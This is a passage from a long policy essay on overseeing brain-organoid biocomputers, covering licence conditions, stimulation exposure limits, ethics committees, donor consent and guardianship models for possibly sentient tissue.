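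In the United States, federal inspectors carried out about 9,800 inspections in 2025, among nearly 16,500 licensees and registrants, according to a government budget document cited by the American Kennel Club (2026), a dog breeders' organisation. The licensees and registrants include pet breeders and exhibitors, so the figures do not show how often inspectors visited laboratories.

Even frequent inspection may not be enough. Envigo bred beagles for laboratories at a federally licensed site in Virginia. From July 2021, inspectors cited it for more than 60 breaches, many of them serious, but the Department of Agriculture did not suspend its licence. In May 2022 the Justice Department searched the site and sued. Envigo's owner then closed the site, and about 4,000 dogs went to new homes. In 2024 two Envigo companies pleaded guilty to criminal charges, one of them to conspiring to break the Animal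 Welfare Act, and agreed to pay more than $35 million.

The inspectors had done their job, but the department that received their reports didn't use its power. A law on hybrid systems could make suspension automatic after certain breaches. Suspension would have to stop the stimulation but not the care, because the tissue would still need feeding.

### Adapting the animal rules to organoids

In *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research*, Koplin and Savulescu adapt the 3Rs to organoids that could plausibly be conscious. Under their limits, which are close to those of Niikawa and colleagues, researchers would use such organoids only if non-conscious material would not do and the expected benefit justified the harm. They would use no more organoids than the work needed, and none with a greater capacity for suffering than it needed. To limit that capacity, researchers could grow simpler organoids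 or edit their genes. If the organoids might feel pain, researchers would anaesthetise them first.

The paper also draws on principles that Tom Beauchamp and David DeGrazia developed for animal research. One of them allows severe, long-term suffering only for a critically important purpose. An organoid that might develop advanced mental abilities would need screening for them. If it had such abilities, researchers would have to meet any resulting needs, possibly including stimulation or company.

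One objection is that nobody should harm a conscious being for someone else's benefit. Koplin and Savulescu reply that absolute bans on such harm usually protect persons, who have abilities such as reasoning and self-awareness that a conscious organoid would probably lack. Like Ishida and colleagues, they also point to experiments on mice, but that comparison won't persuade anyone who thinks those experiments are also wrong.

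The principles can also conflict. The Animals in Science Regulation Unit accepts that a project may need more animals so that each suffers less. A company might similarly have to choose between stimulating one assembloid for ten hours and ten assembloids for an hour each. The better choice depends on whether suffering would build up over time, which nobody knows.

Choosing the simplest organoid also doesn't guarantee the least suffering. Koplin and Savulescu think it plausible that a richer mental life brings a greater capacity for suffering, but a simple being might suffer badly from pain that it couldn't understand or expect to end. Gene editing might remove the signs that reviewers look for but leave the suffering.

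Weighing harm against benefit also depends on honest claims about the benefit. *Rethinking the project licence application and assessment process to maximise 3Rs impacts* (2026), a review that the Home Office commissioned from Britain's national centre for the 3Rs (NC3Rs), found that applicants for animal licences often describe benefits at length in general terms and do not always say which gap in knowledge they intend to fill. A company selling computing time would be even more tempted to describe benefits this way.

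Still, the framework would settle some cases easily. The replacement rule would prevent most commercial computing on sentience candidates, because ordinary chips can do the same work, so no separate ban would be needed. Medical research would have a better case for using sentience candidates.

### A severity scale without signs of suffering

Animal law can use severity limits because people know roughly what hurts a rat. A rat in pain may hunch, stop grooming or lose weight, and painkillers can reverse some of these signs. Even so, the NC3Rs review found that the severity classes could be used much more consistently, and recommended further work on defining severity and cumulative suffering.

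Nobody knows which conditions would be good or bad for an assembloid, if it felt anything. An electric shock hurts a rat because it excites nerves that carry pain signals from the skin and muscles. A pulse from a chip makes neurons fire directly, and we can't tell from its voltage how it might feel. Seizure-like bursts that look alarming on a recording might not be felt at all, since people often lose consciousness during seizures. Koplin and Savulescu suggest that a conscious organoid could suffer from sensory deprivation. A researcher who is worried about a rat can usually stop the procedure, but stopping all stimulation might make an assembloid's situation worse.

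A regulator could limit exposure instead of severity, by capping the strength, rate, duration and unpredictability of stimulation, and how far the tissue's activity could move from its usual pattern. An inspector could check all of these in the company's logs. The exposure classes should have names such as "low exposure" and "high exposure", because "mild" and "severe" would imply that someone had measured suffering.

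Exposure limits might restrict some harmless treatment and allow some that is seriously harmful, but they would at least prevent the most extreme treatment and produce comparable records. The regulator could revise the limits if researchers found a reliable sign of distress.

### A licence for the invented assembloid

The draft below assumes that reviewers have classed the assembloid as a sentience candidate and that the foreign customer is testing an epilepsy drug. Its figures are illustrative because we have no evidence to calculate them from.

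1. The company holds the licence for the premises and the project. A named director answers for compliance.
2. A named carer checks the tissue and its equipment every day and can stop any program without a manager's permission. A deputy covers nights and weekends. Neither earns a bonus from rentals.
3. A neuroscientist from outside the company advises the carer and declares any financial interests.
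4. The company may use one assembloid of up to two million neurons for the epilepsy study. It needs a new decision before adding a brain region, a robot body or another purpose.
5. Before the study starts, the company records 14 days of activity under ordinary conditions as a baseline.
6. Unpredictable stimulation may not exceed ten minutes in any 24 hours, whoever requests it. All other stimulation must stay within the approved strength and rate.
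7. The company logs every pulse and response, the temperature, each change of nutrients, each user's identity and the person on duty. It keeps the raw data for ten years and gives the regulator remote access.
8. The equipment stops the program if it reaches a limit, or if activity stays outside the agreed range around the baseline for five minutes. The carer then restores the ordinary conditions and tells the regulator within a day. The program may restart only after the outside adviser has reviewed it.
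9. The regulator inspects the premises without notice at least once a year. It may suspend the study at any time, but the company must continue the care.

Under this licence, the equipment would have cut off the nine-hour overnight program in the earlier example after ten minutes. If the company had disabled the cut-off, the regulator could have proved the breach from the logs.

The British system of personal licences doesn't suit a customer abroad, whom the regulator can neither train nor supervise. A trained employee of the company should hold the licence instead and approve each program before it runs. To save time, the regulator could publish a set of approved stimulation patterns, and customers would have to justify using anything outside it. NC3Rs recommends a similar library for animal research, where people it consulted thought up to 80% of steps were common enough to standardise.

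The weakest part of the draft is the baseline. If the assembloid was already in distress during the first 14 days, the licence would preserve the distress. Learning could also change the tissue's activity, so the rule might stop a program just as it began to work. The adviser could approve a new baseline if learning changed the activity, but should keep the original for comparison. Otherwise a company could move the baseline a little each month until almost anything was acceptable.

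Inspectors would learn less from looking at a dish of cells than from looking at a rat, so remote checks make more sense for these systems than for lab animals. The checks would need some protection against false logs. During a visit, an inspector could send the system a standard sequence of pulses and compare its response with the company's records.

The licence for a hybrid system should be public except for genuine trade secrets, and its limits on stimulation should never count as one. Licences for animal research are less open. The Home Office publishes a summary of each animal project but keeps the full licence confidential. According to the Animal Legal & Historical Center, the 1986 Act also makes it an offence to disclose information given in confidence about an experiment.

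### Would licensing protect established firms?

Licences can keep competitors out. An established company already has trained staff and years of recordings, and regulators would probably ask it to help write the standards. It might recommend standards that its own equipment already meets. A start-up would have to pay for a carer, a deputy and an outside adviser before it had any customers.

Animal licence fees are modest. In 2024–25 an establishment licence cost £1,007 a year and each personal licence £329. But thousands of licence holders share the regulator's costs. If a separate regulator for hybrid systems cost £300,000 a year and supervised only five operators, each would pay £60,000 a year. Paperwork also costs money, and NC3Rs found that some animal project licences run to several hundred pages.

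An existing regulator could handle licensing and inspection, and public money could cover most of the cost while there are few operators. Licence conditions should set limits without requiring a particular make of equipment, and anyone who meets them should be entitled to a licence. Publishing baseline recordings would also help newcomers, who could otherwise spend years learning what normal activity looks like.

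Large companies would keep some advantage, because they can spread the cost of a night shift over many systems. Removing the night shift would be a poor way to help small firms, since a pump can fail at any hour. A start-up that couldn't afford a night shift could still work with small flat cultures, which wouldn't trigger a review and so would need no licence.

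## Setting up a committee to review projects

Before a regulator can license the invented assembloid, someone has to decide whether it is a sentience candidate and whether a particular project justifies using it. Research institutions usually leave such judgements to committees. American institutions have three kinds of committee that might do this, so suppose for now that the lab and the company are in the United States.

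### Review boards for human subjects

An institutional review board protects people who take part in research. The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) sets out the federal rules for these boards. A board has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. When a project goes to a full meeting, more than half the members must be present, including a non-scientist, and most of those present must vote for the project to approve it. The board can approve a project, require changes or refuse it, and can suspend it later if it causes unexpected serious harm. The institution's managers may block a project that the board approved, but they can't approve one that it refused.

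These powers apply only to research on a "human subject", which the rules define as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information or samples. The donor in the invented case counts as one as long as the lab can tell whose cells it has. If the bank removes the donor's identity before sending the cells, the board usually has nothing to review. The assembloid is hardly a "living individual" in the ordinary sense, so the board doesn't have to consider what might happen to it. Under the rules, boards should also ignore "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", so a member who feared that the project would lead to a trade in sentient tissue couldn't count that as a risk.

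A board may never review the company's work, because the rules cover only research that the federal government conducts, supports or regulates. They also define research as a systematic investigation meant to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A customer who rents the assembloid to sort handwritten digits is buying a service, which doesn't fit that definition even if the government paid for the tissue.

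### Animal care committees

An institutional animal care and use committee checks how a facility treats its research animals. The US regulation *Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC)*, in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires the facility's chief executive to appoint a chair and at least two other members. The members must include a vet with responsibility for the facility's animals and an outsider who represents the community.

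The committee has more ways to discover problems than a human review board. It inspects the premises every six months, looks into complaints from staff and the public, and reviews each project fully at least once every three years. Its reports must include any minority views. If the facility misses a deadline for fixing a serious problem, the committee has 15 business days to report this to the Department of Agriculture. But a single qualified member can approve a project unless a colleague asks for a full review.

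Researchers must tell the committee whether they considered alternatives to painful procedures and assure it that they are not needlessly repeating earlier work. Those would be good questions to ask about the assembloid, but the committee has no authority over tissue in a dish. If a federally funded lab transplanted the assembloid into a rat, the committee would ask whether the rat might suffer, but not whether the human tissue might.

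Animal committees judge a procedure by what a species can normally feel. Participants at the 2025 Asilomar Conference saw that a transplant might change this, even in a rat. Some wanted a broader review for certain transplants, which would consider whether the animal's capacities could change and what behaviour should end the experiment.

The regulation calls the committee "an agent of the research facility". That makes sense for a committee that helps a university run its animal house properly, but such a committee would be a weak check on a company whose chief executive wanted to rent out the tissue for more hours a day.

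### Stem cell committees

Some institutions also have a stem cell research oversight committee. Many of these committees follow the guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR). Its *Laboratory-based Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Embryo Research, and Related Research Activities* (2025) calls for scientists, ethicists, people who know the local law and community members from outside the institution to take part. The committee tells researchers which category a project belongs to, decides whether it is permissible and monitors it.

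This committee is the most likely of the three to understand an assembloid, but the guidelines exempt organoids in a dish from its review. The Asilomar report says researchers must report such work, but category 1A does not require them to. For transplants into the brains of animals after birth, the society relies on the animal committee, with added reviewers who understand stem cells.

The society is much stricter about three-dimensional models of embryos. Researchers must explain why a simpler model would not be enough, propose a limit on how long they will grow the embryo model, and report regularly. Under the society's guidelines, an open-ended time limit is never appropriate. A committee for hybrid systems could adopt all these requirements.

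So an American university could have all three committees, and none would have to ask whether stimulation might harm the assembloid, whether simpler tissue would do or whether the task was worth the risk. Each committee also sees only the projects submitted to it. One working group at Asilomar complained that nobody knows how much neural organoid research is under way.

### Approval does not transfer the duty

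A new committee could ask those questions, but it should not be responsible for the system's welfare. Its members might meet once a month, and they can't feed the tissue or stop a program at night. American animal law already separates these roles. The committee records a fault and a deadline, and the facility has to correct the fault by then.

Approval should not transfer the duty to the committee, because a company would then benefit from getting its plans approved in the vaguest possible terms. Instead, the company should be able to use an approval as evidence that it took reasonable steps, but only if its application was accurate and it followed the conditions. It should lose this defence if it noticed something alarming and carried on because the committee had already approved the project. Committee members should be accountable for declaring their interests and following the procedure,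 but not for every bad outcome, because few people would volunteer if they were.

### Whether committees decide consistently

Approval is weak evidence about a project if it depends on which committee reviews it. Plous and Herzog (2001) tested whether committees reach the same decisions in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, by having American animal committees re-review proposals that another committee had recently decided. The grant record on Grantome describes a plan for 50 committees, with about 500 members in total, to each review four randomly assigned proposals. The published study covered 150 protocols.

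The two sets of decisions were statistically unrelated, and in most cases where one committee had refused approval, the other gave it.

A high rate of agreement between committees can be misleading when they approve most projects. Suppose that two committees each approve 80% of projects at random, independently of each other. Both would approve 64% of the projects and both would refuse 4%, so they would agree on 68% without having learned anything about them.

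Some of the inconsistency may have come from the applications, because committees that have to guess at missing details will often guess differently. Reviewers found that 61% of the protocols were hard to understand, had poor designs or procedures, or gave an unconvincing justification for the type and number of animals.

The method was also flawed because the committees tended to be harsher when giving a second opinion, as *Reports and comments*, a commentary on the study, notes. Plous and Herzog acknowledged this but found that it did not fully explain their result. A committee judging another institution's project also knows less about the laboratory and faces no consequences for a wrong answer. The study is good evidence that the committees of the time were unreliable, but it may exaggerate how unreliable they were. Plous and Herzog suggested better training and a more standardised review.

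Later research has mostly looked at other matters. A search for ways to evaluate research oversight committees found more than 100 publications, but only 17 evaluated American committees that oversee animal research. Many relied on surveys, interviews and observation, which can show how members work but not whether another committee would agree with them. For *Decisions about the Use of Animals in Research*, Schuppli observed committees at four Canadian universities and interviewed 28 of their members. She began by noting that very little was known about how such committees decide or how effective they are.

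Researchers recorded 87 discussions of animal protocols at ten American academic institutions. Members talked most often about pain and distress. They seldom mentioned alternatives to animals or the importance of the research, although some may have considered these when reading the protocols before the meeting. A hybrid systems committee with the same habits would spend its meetings on pain and distress, which it would be least able to assess. It could much more easily judge whether a simpler culture or an ordinary chip would serve the same purpose.

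None of this directly measures how human review boards perform. Since 2020, when several American institutions take part in a federally backed study, the rules have generally required one board to decide for all of them. That prevents contradictory decisions but also removes the second opinion that might have exposed a mistake.

Inconsistency is most dangerous when a company can choose its reviewers. Suppose each committee has a 30% chance of approving a project it should refuse, and the committees' decisions are independent. A company that can try three committees has about a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of getting at least one approval. A law should therefore assign each project to one committee, or at least require applicants to disclose earlier refusals.

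Consistency between committees is not enough either. Two committees could agree about every assembloid and both be wrong, because nobody can check their decisions against what the tissue feels.

### The proposal for biocomputing committees

According to Qazinform's *Lab-grown brain computers spark new ethical debate*, some researchers who build biocomputers argued in *Nature* in July 2026 that new, independent committees should review the ethics of biocomputing projects and consider whether researchers may use existing cell lines. Their main worry is donor consent, because many donors expected their cells to support medical research.

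The proposal ranks three ways of obtaining cells:

1. Researchers create new cell lines from donors who explicitly agree to biocomputing.
2. If they can't do that, they ask earlier donors to consent again.
3. If neither is feasible, an independent ethics committee decides whether they may use the existing cells.

The researchers concede that getting new consent may be difficult, because labs can't always identify or contact the donors of older samples. There is some evidence that donors would care. In a Japanese survey, 36% of participants declined to give broad consent when told that researchers might make brain organoids from their cells.

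American rules address part of this problem. HHS permits broad consent to future research on identifiable samples, but the consent form must describe the types of research well enough for a reasonable person to expect them. It must also warn donors that they may not be told about particular studies, including some they might have refused. Consent only to research on treatments would probably not cover using the cells in a biocomputer. But donors can easily lose this protection, because researchers can remove identifying information and then use the cells without asking again, if the original form mentioned this possibility.

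In the invented case, the bank should look for the donor before the company starts selling access. If the donor refuses, the company should use another cell line. The committee's discretion is for cases where the donor can't be asked, so it can't override a refusal. Similarly, under American rules, a review board can't waive consent for someone who refused to give broad consent.

An easy precaution would be to change donor consent forms now. BioNews' *Securing an ethical future for research using neural organoids* describes the Nuffield Council's recommendation that the forms mention neural organoids and similar models. This would help with future donors but not with cell lines already in storage.

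The ranking protects donors rather than the tissue. An assembloid that could feel might suffer even if its donor had agreed enthusiastically to biocomputing. The committees' wider ethical review could cover the assembloid's welfare, but only if their instructions included it.

### The international process discussed at Asilomar

The more than 70 people who met at Asilomar in November 2025 considered a body that would advise existing committees instead of replacing them. The 2025 Asilomar Conference report gives it five functions:

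- watching publications, conferences and funding for signs of new capabilities;
- bringing scientists, ethicists, patients' advocates, funders and others together regularly;
- writing practical guidance;
- advising and training local committees;
- involving the public.

The local advice would probably be most useful to a regulator. One working group imagined a permanent consultation service that stem cell and animal committees could ask about difficult cases. Few universities employ anyone who can judge whether an organoid's activity is unusual, so sharing specialists would save each committee from having to find its own.

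The seven working groups largely agreed on how the body should operate. They wanted it to be international without one region dominating, open to people outside science, transparent, quick to respond, frank about uncertainty and properly funded. They also wanted it to burden researchers as little as possible. Some of these aims conflict. A body that consults every region and publishes its deliberations will struggle to respond quickly, and monitoring the field properly means asking researchers for information.

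The groups did not decide whether to create a new organisation, whom it would answer to or how often it would meet. Funding is also a problem, because government grants can disappear and industry money creates conflicts of interest. Most groups preferred guidance to binding rules. They suggested that journals could require proof of ethics review and funders could make compliance a condition of grants. Neither measure would have much effect on a company that funded its own research and did not want to publish it.

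Collins reports in *Building a framework for oversight of neural organoid and assembloid research* that people at the meeting widely felt fixed prohibitions could hinder treatments. Patients' advocates there said they did not want medical research to slow down. These concerns about medicine are little reason to avoid firm limits on commercial computing.

The report recommends spending two or three years on draft guidelines, a monitoring system and a design for a permanent organisation. The guidelines would cover animal welfare, donor consent, misuse, communication and clinical treatment, a list that omits the welfare of the organoids themselves. The report leaves the thresholds for sentience, and what should follow from crossing them, to a parallel academic discussion. Work on the guidelines would not normally be held up for that discussion, so it can begin without a theory of consciousness.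 But a regulator who waited for the guidelines might get no help with the assembloid.

### Welfare officers inside companies

A company could also appoint someone to consider welfare before any project reaches a committee. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues proposed that AI companies do this for their software. Anthropic hired Kyle Fish to research AI welfare in 2024, and the next year it let some of its models end persistently abusive conversations.

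Biocomputer companies would benefit from a welfare officer with the power to stop a product, a role that goes further than a researcher's. The officer would see a design while it was still easy to change and could tell engineers that a customer's task didn't need thalamic tissue. But because the officer would depend on the company for salary and promotion, the role would work better as an addition to outside review than as a substitute for it.

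### In-house, commercial or public

The regulator could let each operator run its own committee, allow private firms to sell reviews, or create one public committee. American rules for human research permit the first two. An institution may rely on a board that another organisation runs, provided that the two organisations document who is responsible for what.

| | In-house committee | Commercial committee | Public committee |
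|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Low, because the company appoints the members | Limited, because the company chooses and pays the reviewer | Highest, if members have no financial ties to operators |
| Expertise | Knows the equipment well but may lack specialists in consciousness | Can hire specialists and learn from several companies' projects | Can gather the country's few specialists in one place |
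| Speed | Fastest | Fast, because clients pay for speed | Slowest, unless the law sets deadlines |
| Reach over privately funded work | Only companies that volunteer, unless a law requires review | The same | Every operator, if a statute says so |

A commercial committee might do careful work, but it would know that a disappointed client could go elsewhere. With only a handful of operators in the country, one public committee could review all their applications, and the same members would see every case. The main disadvantage of a single committee is that a mistaken view held by a few influential members would affect the whole industry.

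BioNews' *Expanded oversight of embryo model research recommended* describes a UK code of practice that proposes a national oversight committee and a register for embryo model research. A hybrid systems committee could keep a register too, so that members could look up their past decisions on comparable tissue.

### A committee for the invented case

Suppose that in England, Parliament creates a public committee, and the regulator needs its approval to license a sentience candidate. The numbers below are illustrative.

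**Members.** The regulator appoints nine people for four years each:

- two neuroscientists, one of whom studies consciousness in patients who can't communicate;
- a stem cell biologist who grows organoids;
- an engineer who works with electrode chips;
- an animal welfare scientist;
- an ethicist;
- a lawyer;
- two lay members, one of them a patient with a brain disorder or a relative of one.

Nobody who has worked for an operator or owned shares in one during the past three years may vote. Because the field is so small, this rule would exclude some of the people who know most. They could still give evidence, as outside experts do for the American committees.

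**Quorum and voting.** At least six members must attend, including the consciousness specialist and a lay member. A project needs five votes for approval, however many attend. Before discussing whether a system is a sentience candidate, each member grades the evidence alone, so that a confident colleague can't sway the rest. A majority of those present can class it as a candidate, but three votes are enough to make it an investigation priority, because it would be odd to treat the question as closed when a third of an expert committee sees a realistic possibility of sentience.

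The company must explain why simpler tissue or an ordinary computer would not be enough, what the project would achieve, how long it would last and what would make the company stop. For the epilepsy study, all four questions have plausible answers.

**Renewed review.** Approval lasts for a year at most. The company must return sooner if:

- it wants to make any change for which its licence requires a new decision;
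- the number of living neurons rises by more than a fifth;
- the equipment has automatically stopped programs three times in a month;
- another operator is going to take over the tissue;
- new research gives a reason to reclassify tissue of this type.

The committee has 30 working days to decide, and a project is not automatically approved if the committee misses that deadline. Between meetings, the chair and one scientist may approve a change that reduces stimulation, but only the full committee may approve an increase.

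**Appeals.** The committee gives written reasons for a refusal, and the company may respond in writing or in person, as applicants can under both sets of American rules. If the committee still refuses, the company may appeal to three people who took no part in the decision. Any stimulation the committee has stopped stays off during the appeal, but care continues.

A company has reason to appeal against a refusal but not an approval, so over time appeals could only make the committee more lenient. To balance this, any two members who voted against a project could send its approval to the same appeal panel.

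The committee should also test its reliability. It could send its first ten applications to a similar committee abroad, without revealing its decisions, and then publish both committees' decisions. Ten cases are too few to estimate the rate of disagreement precisely, but they would show whether the committees disagreed often enough for the regulator to tighten the criteria before many more systems depended on them.

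## Appointing a guardian

After the committee approves the epilepsy study, the company will still face choices about the assembloid that the committee did not foresee. Nobody has shown that the assembloid, or any real hybrid system, has anything at stake in these choices. If it does, there is a case for a guardian who considers only the assembloid, because the people making the choices either work for the company or have to weigh the tissue against patients who might benefit.

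### Carer, guardian and advocate

A carer keeps the system in good condition. In the draft licence, the carer is the employee who checks the tissue every day and can stop a program. A guardian makes decisions on the system's behalf, such as whether to accept a change in how the company uses it. An advocate argues for the system's protection before whoever makes the decisions, but does not make them.

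These roles are easy to confuse because parents perform all of them. A parent feeds a toddler, agrees to an operation and complains if the hospital does it badly. That usually works because most parents love their children, but a company has no such attachment to an assembloid.

Suppose the company held all three roles and a customer offered to pay for twice as many hours. As guardian, the company would decide whether to accept an offer that doubled its own income. As advocate, it would have to argue against itself, and as carer it would keep the records that showed whether the change did any harm. Even two roles can conflict. A carer who was also the guardian would have to decide how to handle her own mistakes, and a guardian who was also the advocate would be poorly placed to argue that a compromise she had just accepted went too far.

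There is a decent case for making a researcher the guardian. The researcher who grew the tissue has watched it for months, can tell a worrying change from a loose electrode, and is nearby when a decision is urgent. An outsider would have to ask her what the recordings meant. Researchers can also be right about what is good for their subjects. Mark Kline, who enrolled Texas foster children in AIDS drug trials, told the Associated Press that excluding them would have denied them the best treatments of the time (*AIDS Drugs Tested On Foster Kids*, an AP review published by CBS News).

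But a researcher can't set aside her interest in finishing the study, so the law should appoint someone else as guardian and require her to share what she knows by answering the guardian's questions. Those AIDS trials also show what can happen when researchers judge whether their own subjects need outside protection.

### Advocates for children in state care

In American research on children, parents normally give permission. Nobody appoints or pays them, and only a court can take away their authority. A ward of the state may have no parent who can give permission. *Wards*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires each ward to have an advocate, in addition to any guardian, if the research carries more than minimal risk and offers the child no direct benefit. The advocate must have suitable experience, act in the child's best interests throughout the study, and have no other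 connection with the research, the investigators or the organisation that acts as guardian. Members of the review board may serve as advocates, and one advocate may act for several children.

The rule does not specify who pays the advocate, who can remove one, or whether an advocate's objection keeps a child out of the study. Federal guidance, *Who may be advocates for children involved in research that are wards* (2010), adds that whoever makes the appointment should have no interest in the research. It suggests a case worker as one possible advocate, but one employed by the agency with custody of the child seems to fail the independence test.

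The rule also does not apply to risky research that might benefit the child. Mueenuddin and Kodish (2008), in *Role of Independent Advocates for Research Subjects Who Are Child Wards*, support Varma and Wendler's (2008) proposal, in *Research Involving Wards of the State*, to give wards an advocate in these studies too when no parent can protect them. Mueenuddin and Kodish would also limit the number of children each advocate takes on, because weighing the risks and benefits for each child takes time.

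That gap mattered in the AIDS trials of the 1980s and 1990s. Researchers often decided that a drug might help the children who took it, which meant that federal law required no advocate. Some had promised to provide advocates anyway. CBS News reported that Illinois officials believed none of their nearly 200 foster children in the studies had one, despite a signed guarantee. New York City's policy required advocates, but the city could find records of them for only 142 of 465 children. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for the research, did not track whether anyone appointed advocates.

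New York then commissioned an outside investigation. *The Experiences of New York City Foster Children in HIV/AIDS Clinical Trials* (Ross, Lifflander and colleagues, 2009) identified 532 foster children who had taken part in trials or observational studies. Researchers often misunderstood the advocate's role, and in at least six cases the person appointed had ties that federal rules forbid. The investigators found no death caused directly by a trial drug, but the state health department would not let them see the medical records, so the episode is weak evidence about whether advocates would have prevented harm. It does provide strong evidence that a legal right to an advocate can go unused for years without anyone noticing. HHS maintained in 2005 that the existing rules gave adequate protection, but some researchers had not followed those rules.

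### Representatives for adults

American researchers who want to study an adult who lacks the capacity to consent need permission from a "legally authorised representative". State law usually determines who this is, and often gives priority to a court-appointed guardian or a close relative. Where no law applies, researchers can ask whoever the institution's policy allows to consent to ordinary medical care on the person's behalf. Relatives normally do this unpaid, while a professional guardian may take a fee from the person's own money. The representative can refuse permission or withdraw the person from the study, and a court can replace a guardian it appointed.

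England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 treats most research on people who cannot consent differently, though not drug trials. The researcher must consult someone who cares for the person unpaid or takes an interest in their welfare. If there is nobody, the researcher nominates someone unconnected with the project. This adviser says what the person would probably have wanted, and if the adviser says they would have declined, the researcher must leave them out. The researcher must also normally stop doing anything to which the person appears to object.

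Representatives are only moderately good at predicting what people want. David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies in 2006 and found that relatives and other representatives correctly predicted patients' treatment choices 68% of the time. Some guardians abuse their position. In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office described 20 cases in which guardians had taken a total of $5.4 million from 158 people in their care. A guardian for a hybrid system would control little money, but could neglect the job for years without the system complaining.

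### The office that speaks for the Whanganui River

New Zealand's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* made the Whanganui River a legal person and created an office, Te Pou Tupua, to act in its name. Two people hold the office jointly. The arrangement came from a settlement between the Crown and the Māori people of the river, who regard the river as a living whole.

The iwi (tribes) with interests in the river nominate one representative, the government nominates the other, and both sides appoint the pair for three years. The two sides can remove a representative only by agreement, so the government can't dismiss one on its own for opposing a dam. The settlement deed, *Ruruku Whakatupua* (2014), requires the representatives to act jointly and only in the river's interests. Under the deed, the government contributes NZ$200,000 a year for 20 years towards the office's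 costs. The two sides also set any fees by agreement.

The representatives can speak for the river in official proceedings, manage land vested in it and administer a fund for its health. But companies don't need their consent to take or dam its water, and the 2017 Act preserved existing permits. An authority deciding on a new permit can treat the representatives' office as an affected party, which lets them argue their case. They are therefore closer to guardians of the riverbed, since some uses of it may need their consent, but closer to advocates for the water.

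People with other interests in the river have a separate strategy group of up to 17 members. The power company Genesis Energy appoints one of them, which lets the company express its views without becoming one of the river's representatives. The office must also publish an annual report, and the Auditor-General audits it.

The joint appointments have been slow. Te Arawhiti's *Te Awa Tupua* (2020), a paper from the government office for relations with Māori, records that the first took more than six months. When the pandemic delayed the next round, the office was about to fall vacant because the law did not let the representatives stay on. The government used emergency powers to extend their term by nine months, to June 2021 (New Zealand Government, 2020). One of them stepped down that year, and RNZ's *Crown and iwi appoint new 'face and voice' of Whanganui River* (2021) reported her replacement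 in October. In 2022, Parliament let representatives remain until a successor takes over. This history shows that a guardian's law needs a rule for what happens when a term ends, though it doesn't show whether the representatives have made the river healthier.

*The legal personhood of human brain organoids* (Kataoka, Lee and Sawai, 2023) suggests that organoids could have similar guardians if the law ever made them legal persons. The guardians would ensure that researchers behaved responsibly. That is more the job of an inspector or an ethics committee than of a guardian, who should make decisions on behalf of one particular system.

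The river is also easier to represent than an assembloid. Its people have known it for generations, the Act lists the values its representatives must uphold, and scientists can measure whether the water is clean. An assembloid has no such history, and nobody can measure whether its life is going well.

### Connecticut's advocates for cats and dogs

In 2016 Connecticut passed Desmond's Law, named after a dog whose killer avoided a conviction through a programme for first offenders. It allows a judge to appoint an advocate in cases about the welfare or custody of a cat or dog. Advocates are volunteers, either lawyers or supervised law students, and the judge picks from a list that the state's agriculture department keeps. They can read records, talk to vets and other witnesses, attend hearings and make recommendations to the court. Formally they represent "the interests of justice" rather than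 the animal.

The advocates can do research that a busy prosecutor has no time for. Their effect on outcomes is hard to measure because judges choose which cases get an advocate and may choose the worst. Comparing sentences with and without an advocate would therefore partly reflect differences in the crimes.

Under the law, an animal can have an advocate while remaining somebody's property, so a hybrid system would not need legal personhood to have one. But an advocate appointed only once a prosecution has begun is usually too late to prevent the harm, so the assembloid needs one before the company changes the program.

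| Model | Who appoints | Who pays | Main power | Who can remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Nobody; the law recognises the parent | Nobody | Permits or refuses research | A court |
| Advocate for a US child ward | Depends on the institution or state | The federal rule does not specify | Acts for the child's best interests, with no stated veto | The federal rule does not specify |
| Representative for a US adult | State law or a court | Usually nobody; sometimes the person's estate | Permits or refuses research | A court, if it made the appointment |
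| Whanganui River office | The iwi and the government jointly | The Crown contributes a fixed sum | Acts for the river, but can't veto water use | Both nominators, by agreement |
| Connecticut animal advocate | A judge | Nobody | Makes recommendations to the court | Not set out in the law; presumably the judge |

### What the assembloid would choose

Under substituted judgment, one of the two standards guardians generally use, the guardian makes the choice the being would make if it could. If a woman with dementia had always refused blood transfusions on religious grounds, her guardian should refuse one for her, even if the guardian thinks she is wrong. This standard respects people's control over their own lives, but it depends on evidence of what they valued.

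American courts have disagreed about whether substituted judgment, which means deciding as the person would have chosen, makes sense for someone who never had the relevant preferences. In 1977 Massachusetts' highest court used it for Joseph Saikewicz, a 67-year-old man with leukaemia and a profound intellectual disability since birth. The court tried to work out what he would have chosen if he were competent, while taking his incompetence into account, and allowed doctors to withhold chemotherapy. Four years later, New York's highest court compared this exercise to asking "if it snowed all summer would it then be winter?" and rejected it for John Storar, who had cancer and a similar disability.

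New York had the better argument, and it is even stronger for an assembloid. Saikewicz could at least show fear and discomfort, and people who knew him could describe what upset him. A guardian would have to invent a mind for an assembloid to imagine what it would want if it were competent, and could give that mind any opinion. For example, the guardian could imagine an assembloid that wanted to cure epilepsy and would agree to the study, or one that wanted to be left alone and would refuse.

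We can't infer what the tissue would want from the donor's wishes either. The donor shares the tissue's genes, but identical twins also share genes, and we don't decide what one twin wants by asking the other. A donor's objection to biocomputing is a reason not to use the cells, but it isn't evidence about what the tissue would choose.

### What would be good for it

A guardian applying the best-interests standard chooses what would be good for the being, regardless of what it might have chosen. The standard suits infants, who have needs but no settled views. Mueenuddin and Kodish illustrate it with drugs that carry a 5% risk of fatal poisoning. The risk is worth taking for a 40% chance of curing an otherwise fatal cancer, but not for a 90% chance of raising a child's IQ by ten points, because that benefit, though more likely, is much smaller.

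A guardian can make those judgements for a child because we know roughly how bad death is and how much ten IQ points matter. The assembloid's guardian doesn't know how likely the harms are or how bad they would be. More stimulation might hurt it, relieve something like boredom or make no difference.

Testing an epilepsy drug on an assembloid does it no good, so a guardian bound strictly by its best interests would have to refuse any study that carried a risk, even if the guardian knew more about those interests. American rules avoid this result for children by letting parents permit research with limited risk and no direct benefit. A guardian for a hybrid system would need similar discretion.

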